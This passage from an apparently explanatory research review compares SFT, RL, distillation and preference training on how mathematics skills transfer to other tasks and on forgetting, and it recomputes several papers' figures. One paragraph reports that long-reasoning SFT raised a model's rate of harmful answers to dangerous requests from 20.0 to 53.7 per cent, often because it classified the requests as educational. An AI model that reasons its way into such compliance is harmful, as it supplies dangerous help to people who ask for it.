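$$\mathrm{gain} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{a_i}{b_i} - 1 \right)$$

where $b_i$ is the score on benchmark $i$ before training and $a_i$ is the score after it. The Transferability Index divides this by the relative gain in mathematics:

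$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{gain}_{\mathrm{group}}}{\mathrm{gain}_{\mathrm{mathematics}}}$$

If mathematics scores rise by 50 per cent on average, and coding and science scores by 10 per cent, the index for other reasoning is 20. A negative index means that scores outside mathematics fell while mathematics scores rose.

The paper lists the index for nine SFT models and six RL models. On other reasoning tasks, the index was positive for eight of the SFT models and all of the RL models. On non-reasoning tasks, it was negative for all of the SFT models and positive for five of the RL models.

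Different starting points may explain part of RL's apparent advantage. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, while all the RL models started from base models, which had lower scores to begin with and so less room to fall. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the SFT model OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0 to 47.7, while the RL model SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4 to 48.4. The index records a large loss for OpenThinker2-7B and a gain for SimpleRL-7B, although the two ended up about equally good at following instructions.

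### The same problems with SFT and RL

The controlled experiment removes this difference. All three trained models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, Qwen3-32B generated the solutions, and the researchers kept those with the right final answer. One SFT model was trained on solutions that included Qwen3-32B's long thinking, and the other on solutions generated with thinking turned off. The RL model was trained using GRPO, with a reward for each correct final answer.

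| Test | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics, average** | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| **Other reasoning, average** | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
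| **Non-reasoning, average** | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The averages here are calculated from the individual scores. The paper lists the RL model's average on other reasoning tasks as 60.0, but the model's four scores average 51.0. Using 51.0 reduces its lead over the thinking SFT model from 14.7 points to 5.7.

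The RL model improved on all eight tests outside mathematics. Its gain of 15.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, is about three standard errors by the unpaired formula. Both SFT models became worse at coding and at every non-reasoning task.

### Recomputing the index

Recomputing the index for other reasoning from the same scores puts the thinking SFT model slightly ahead of the RL model, at 85.7 to 83.9. The values printed in the paper put the RL model ahead, at 79.6 to 68.6.

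| Model | Other reasoning | Without ACPBench | Non-reasoning | Without CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, thinking | 85.7 | −0.5 | −41.2 | −37.4 |
| SFT, non-thinking | 741.5 | −24.9 | −250.2 | −246.7 |
| RL | 83.9 | 15.0 | 29.3 | 4.6 |

The non-thinking SFT model has by far the highest index for other reasoning, and also the lowest index for non-reasoning tasks. Both results arise because the index divides by the improvement in mathematics scores, which was smallest for this model, at an average of only 18 per cent.

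Low starting scores also distort the index. ACPBench accounts for 87 per cent of the RL model's relative gain on other reasoning, because its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, more than six times the starting value. CoQA, which rose from 10.0 to 28.2, accounts for 88 per cent of the relative gain on non-reasoning tasks. Without these two benchmarks, the RL model's indices are still positive but much smaller. In the audit, two starting models scored zero on both AIME tests, so their relative gains on those tests are undefined. The change in points on each benchmark is easier to interpret.

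### How much of the change is answer format

Huan and colleagues used the multiple-choice part of ACPBench. The base model scored 10.7 per cent, which is worse than guessing unless each question has at least ten options, so the scoring program probably could not read many of its answers. All three trained models scored between 65 and 69 per cent, including the one that had barely improved at mathematics. The simplest explanation is that they learned to finish with an answer the program could read. Some may also have become better at planning, but we can't tell how much from these scores.

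Format can also explain some of the losses. The finished Qwen3-14B, which its developers trained for general use, can answer with or without thinking. It scored 2.6 on CoQA, 5.5 on HaluEval and 42.9 on IFEval with thinking on, and 44.1, 70.7 and 90.5 with thinking off. A lost ability can't explain the gap, because both sets of scores come from the same model, so the tests must penalise something about the long responses. The thinking SFT model's scores on these three tests were close to the finished model's with thinking on.

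This doesn't explain why the non-thinking SFT model also did badly on IFEval and HaluEval, or why both SFT models got worse on LiveCodeBench, where thinking helps the finished model greatly. Ignoring the requested format is also a real problem for users. In one example, a user asked the model to repeat the request and then write a resignation email. The RL model did both, while the SFT model spent thousands of tokens going over the instructions. But this kind of fault may be much easier to fix than lost knowledge.

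A later study with a similar design, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics and tested on 12 general reasoning tasks. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2, the RL model scored 45.7, and a model trained on solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1. Random guessing would score about 10. MMLU-Pro alone adds 3.7 points to the RL model's lead over the model trained on solutions in the 12-task average.

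### Long reasoning, short solutions and more passes

Within SFT, the type of solution makes a large difference to transfer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five ways of teaching a model mathematics. To test short solutions, they trained Mistral-7B on ordinary chats mixed with one of two mathematics datasets, and compared it with a version trained only on the chats.

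| Mathematics data | GSM8K | Average of eight general reasoning tests | Tests that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 42.9 | |
| Short written solutions | 72.4 | 41.7 | 2 of 8 |
| Short solutions with code | 67.9 | 42.4 | 2 of 8 |

Mathematics improved greatly, while general reasoning got slightly worse. The average losses were only 1.2 and 0.6 points, but scores fell on six of the eight tests with both datasets. Continued pretraining on mathematical text, in which the model learns to predict ordinary documents, did better in one case. DeepSeekMath improved on six of the eight tests over the model it came from, but Rho-Math, another such model, improved on only four.

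Training on long solutions had a different effect. LIMO is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on 817 mathematics problems, with solutions in which the writer checks and corrects the work. Its scores rose by a relative 10.2 per cent on GPQA and 11.8 per cent on LogiQA, a logic test. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMO also wrote much longer answers outside mathematics, and they suggest that it had learned to reason at length on any subject. Two models trained with RL on mathematics also improved on general reasoning.

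The size of LIMO's gain depends heavily on how one measures it. In the audit by Huan and colleagues, the same model's GPQA-Diamond score rose from 40.4 to 62.3, a relative gain of 54 per cent. The two studies may have used different GPQA questions, and they allowed different answer lengths, but both found a gain. The audit found only small losses for LIMO on non-reasoning tasks, such as a fall from 79.1 to 75.9 on IFEval, so SFT on mathematics does not always cause severe forgetting.

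#### The dip in early training

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that earlier studies often stopped SFT too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 long solutions written by Qwen3-32B, the same two models as in the controlled experiment. After one pass, the model did well on mathematics but gained little on other tasks, as in earlier studies. They then ran a schedule of eight passes.

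| Test | Start | Lowest point | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 14.8 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8 | 28.3 | 63.3 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 36.1 | 68.9 |

Scores were lowest a quarter of the way through the first pass. At that point, the average answer to a GPQA question had grown from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000, and the model often continued unproductive lines of reasoning. By the end of training, the average had fallen to 9,000 tokens and far more answers were correct. The SFT models in the controlled experiment trained for only one and a half passes, so they may have been partway through a similar recovery.

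More training did not help every model. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained in the same way, scored slightly lower on MATH500 after eight passes than before, and its answers stayed very long. Ren and colleagues suggest that small models copy the length of the solutions without learning the reasoning in them.

Their data comparisons also show that short solutions do not always hurt. Qwen3-14B-Base still improved slightly on LiveCodeBench, to 40.3, and on IFEval, to 71.7, when they trained it on the Qwen3-32B solutions with the thinking removed. Training on human-written NuminaMath solutions to the same problems lowered these scores to 20.4 and 52.8. Many of the human-written solutions skip steps, so quality probably matters as well as length.

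Another dataset consisted of long attempts at Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It contains almost no mathematical knowledge, yet training on it raised MATH500 to 91.5 and LiveCodeBench to 43.8. This is some of the better evidence that habits such as checking a result and abandoning an approach that fails can carry over to other subjects. The benefit did not extend to every kind of task, as IFEval fell to 61.3.

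The habit of persisting also made the model less safe. After training on long mathematics solutions, it gave harmful answers to 53.7 per cent of a set of dangerous requests, up from 20.0 per cent. With short versions of the same solutions, the figure was 23.3 per cent. The long-reasoning model's reasoning often led it to comply, for example by classifying the request as educational.

#### Matching the amount of data

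Hou and colleagues raise a different objection to the usual comparison of SFT with RL. SFT typically uses one correct solution per problem, whereas their RL run sampled eight answers to each. When they used about 39,000 correct solutions for SFT, as many as RL had found, its general reasoning scores came close to those of RL. Adding 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to match the total number used in RL, made the scores roughly equal. This benefit from wrong solutions is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that even pairs with a wrong preferred answer could improve a model.

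The best SFT model did better than RL. Nine tenths of its training data came from the RL-trained model and one tenth from Qwen3-14B. The result shows that SFT can transfer well with the right data, but a developer would have to run RL first to follow this recipe. Given the MMLU-Pro scores, some of the improvement may be in answer format.

Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO, using the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on GPQA-Diamond (63.3 to 51.2) and LiveCodeBench (55.1 to 44.0), with mixed results on general abilities. But their GRPO model scored only 19.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 55.7 for the RL model that Huan and colleagues trained from the same base, so the GRPO run was evidently far from the best the method can do. Ren and colleagues also warn against reading the result as a general ranking.

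In a small experiment, RL on English mathematics problems transferred better to other languages than SFT did. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 English problems. SFT raised the English MATH500 score from 74.8 to 76.8 but lowered the average for other languages from 48.5 to 48.2. GRPO raised both scores, to 79.2 and 51.7. Both methods used the same number of problems but probably not the same number of answers, so the objection about unequal data applies here too.

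### Which problems and which teacher

GRPO itself can transfer more or less well depending on which problems it concentrates on. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, propose a variant called CoDaPO, which gives each problem the weight

$$v = c\,\big(1 - 4(d - \tfrac{1}{2})^2\big)$$

Here $d$ is the share of the sampled answers that are wrong, and $c$ measures the model's confidence, based on its average log-probability per token. A problem with half its answers wrong gets a weight of $c$, one with a single wrong answer out of eight gets $0.44c$, and one that the model always or never solves gets zero. CoDaPO also samples more answers to the problems with the highest weights, within the same training budget.

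The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained only on MATH and tested on other subjects.

| Training | MMLU (knowledge) | GPQA (science) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 9.9 | 29.3 |
| GRPO | 43.5 | 19.7 | 34.8 |
| CoDaPO | 44.8 | 24.5 | 50.6 |

The first two columns are weak evidence of transfer. Both tests offer four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent, and the starting model scored far below that. On GPQA, even the CoDaPO model did no better than guessing. The coding result is more convincing, because guessing would not produce a working program. The CoDaPO model solved 35 more of the 164 problems than the starting model, a difference of about four standard errors, while the GRPO model solved only nine more. This suggests that the choice of problems affects transfer, though the evidence comes from one small model already specialised in mathematics.

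#### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer and a teacher model scores every token in it, so training doesn't require a known correct answer. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. If a token has a probability of 0.3 under the student and 0.6 under the teacher, the training signal is $\log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$.

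*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to separate the effect of the prompts' subject from the effect of the teacher. When the teacher and student came from the same original model, students trained only on mathematics prompts approached the teacher's level in coding, and students trained on coding or science prompts approached its level in mathematics. When the teacher came from a different original model, coding prompts worked much better than mathematics prompts for coding.

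The science results show the teacher's influence most clearly. Nemotron-1.5B, a teacher that was good at science, raised the student's GPQA-Diamond score by about the same amount with mathematics prompts as with science prompts. Another teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was worse at science than the student and lowered the student's score with both kinds of prompt. Training on mathematics problems that the teacher never solved also helped as much as training on those it always solved. The student evidently learned the teacher's general way of answering, whether it was good or bad.

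In preference training, the preferred answers often come from a stronger teacher model. If a student model improves at science after training on the teacher's mathematics solutions, it may have picked up something the teacher learned from science data. The gains in science and coding that Lee and colleagues reported with Nemotron-8B could have arisen this way. In the RL experiments, no teacher writes or scores the answers, so any transfer has to come from the problems, the reward and what the model already knew.

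### Whether models forget less when they move less

Huan and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to how little it changes the model. On MATH500 questions, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.372 for the non-thinking SFT model and 0.084 for the RL model. On IFEval, the figures were 0.283 and 0.019.

They also measured changes in the models' internal representations. They used principal component analysis to reduce the hidden states at each layer to two coordinates and calculated how far the average position moved during training.

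| Tasks | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.2 | 21.4 | 8.5 |
| Other reasoning | 6.7 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| Non-reasoning | 38.2 | 113.7 | 36.9 |

The RL model moved least in every group, but the last row does not fit the explanation well. On non-reasoning tasks, the thinking SFT model moved only slightly farther than the RL model, yet it lost about 25 points while the RL model gained almost 8.

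Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the fullest case for the explanation in *RL's Razor*. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Even without a KL penalty, the GRPO models kept more of their earlier abilities than SFT models with the same accuracy on the new task. The difference was largest in mathematics.

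Models forgot more as their KL divergence from the starting model increased, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 per cent in a small image classifier. Changes in the weights or hidden states were much worse predictors of forgetting.

The proposed reason is that on-policy training can reinforce only answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with a probability of 0.3, correct answer B with 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training keeps only the correct samples, A ends up at 0.75 and B at 0.25, and the KL divergence from the starting model is $\ln 2.5 = 0.92$. If someone instead trains the model with SFT on a dataset that contains only B, the divergence is $\ln 10 = 2.30$. Both models are now always right, but the second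 has moved further. (This is the divergence in Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem. The best predictor in their experiments was the divergence in the opposite direction.)

If this account is right, SFT on suitable data should cause as little forgetting as RL, and it did. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. In the image classifier, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence gave a better balance than RL.

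#### Replications and rebuttals

Later work agrees more about the difference between SFT and RL than about its cause. *GFT* (2026) found that SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B produced the largest KL divergence and made the model perform substantially worse on two sets of simple word problems, while GRPO largely preserved its abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller divergences and less forgetting with GRPO. But it found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so divergence explained about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

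*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found an even weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting. Larger divergences went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation used only six models, so these results are a reason for caution about the relationship but do not refute it.

The inconsistency may come partly from which task researchers use to measure the divergence. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting that uses the divergence on the earlier task. A small divergence on the new task protects against forgetting only if the two tasks have similar data. A model could stay close to its starting point on mathematics problems and still change a great deal on conversations, so a developer should measure the divergence on both.

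*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar practical conclusion from theory. In its simplified model, SFT on new data alone can eliminate an old behaviour, but if a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data shows the old behaviour, the model retains it with a weight of $\lambda$. RL retains the old behaviour when its target explicitly includes that behaviour. Mixing some general data into a mathematics dataset is therefore a way to limit forgetting.

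The strongest challenge to the role of on-policy data comes from *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026). They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one, independently varying whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers, the direction of the KL loss and the learning rate, with three random seeds for each setting. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Which model wrote the answers made little difference to forgetting.

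These results are consistent with the idea that models forget less when training changes them less, since a lower learning rate usually means a smaller change. But they contradict the claim that on-policy data is necessary to reduce forgetting. With one direction of the KL loss, the lower learning rate avoided most of the forgetting while barely reducing performance on the new task. On-policy data still helped the student solve harder versions of Countdown, so it may help generalisation more than retention.

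In their controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT, fifty times the $10^{-6}$ they used for RL. The two rates are not directly comparable because the two losses produce gradients of different sizes, but Piskorz and colleagues saw severe forgetting at the same SFT rate. Repeating the SFT run at a lower rate would take little compute and would help check how much of the drop in performance the learning rate caused.

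### Preference losses in the same comparison

In one experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods, including an offline preference loss, on chemistry questions to find out whether RL's advantage comes from on-policy data or from learning from wrong answers.

| Method | Source of answers | Learns from wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model | No |
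| SimPO | Fixed data | Yes |
| SFT | Fixed data | No |

The two methods that used the current model's answers both led to small KL divergences and little forgetting. SimPO behaved like SFT, which suggests that adding dispreferred answers does not by itself protect a model from forgetting.

The experiment does not establish that DPO behaves like SimPO, though it might be expected to. DPO uses a reference model and SimPO does not, and both responses in the SimPO pairs came from outside the model. The experiment had no condition using DPO pairs sampled from the starting checkpoint, which would fall between the two groups. It also covered only one subject, which was not mathematics.

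Two studies that used DPO itself give a more favourable impression. *StatLLaMA* (2026) trained a model for statistics. After SFT had weakened the model's general abilities, DPO restored much of its performance on GSM8K and ARC without harming its ability in statistics. GRPO often brought small gains but damaged general abilities. However, the researchers applied both methods to only one of the SFT checkpoints, and on that checkpoint DPO slightly lowered the GSM8K score.

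*MetaGDPO* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with SFT, DPO and a version of DPO that learns from a group of answers, then tested the resulting models on mathematics, common sense and safety. The group version beat SFT by an average of nearly 17 per cent and ordinary DPO by about 3 per cent, so ordinary DPO also did much better than SFT on average. SFT was better on safety. The comparison had no RL model, and none of these three studies trained SFT, DPO and RL models on the same mathematics problems and then tested them on other subjects.
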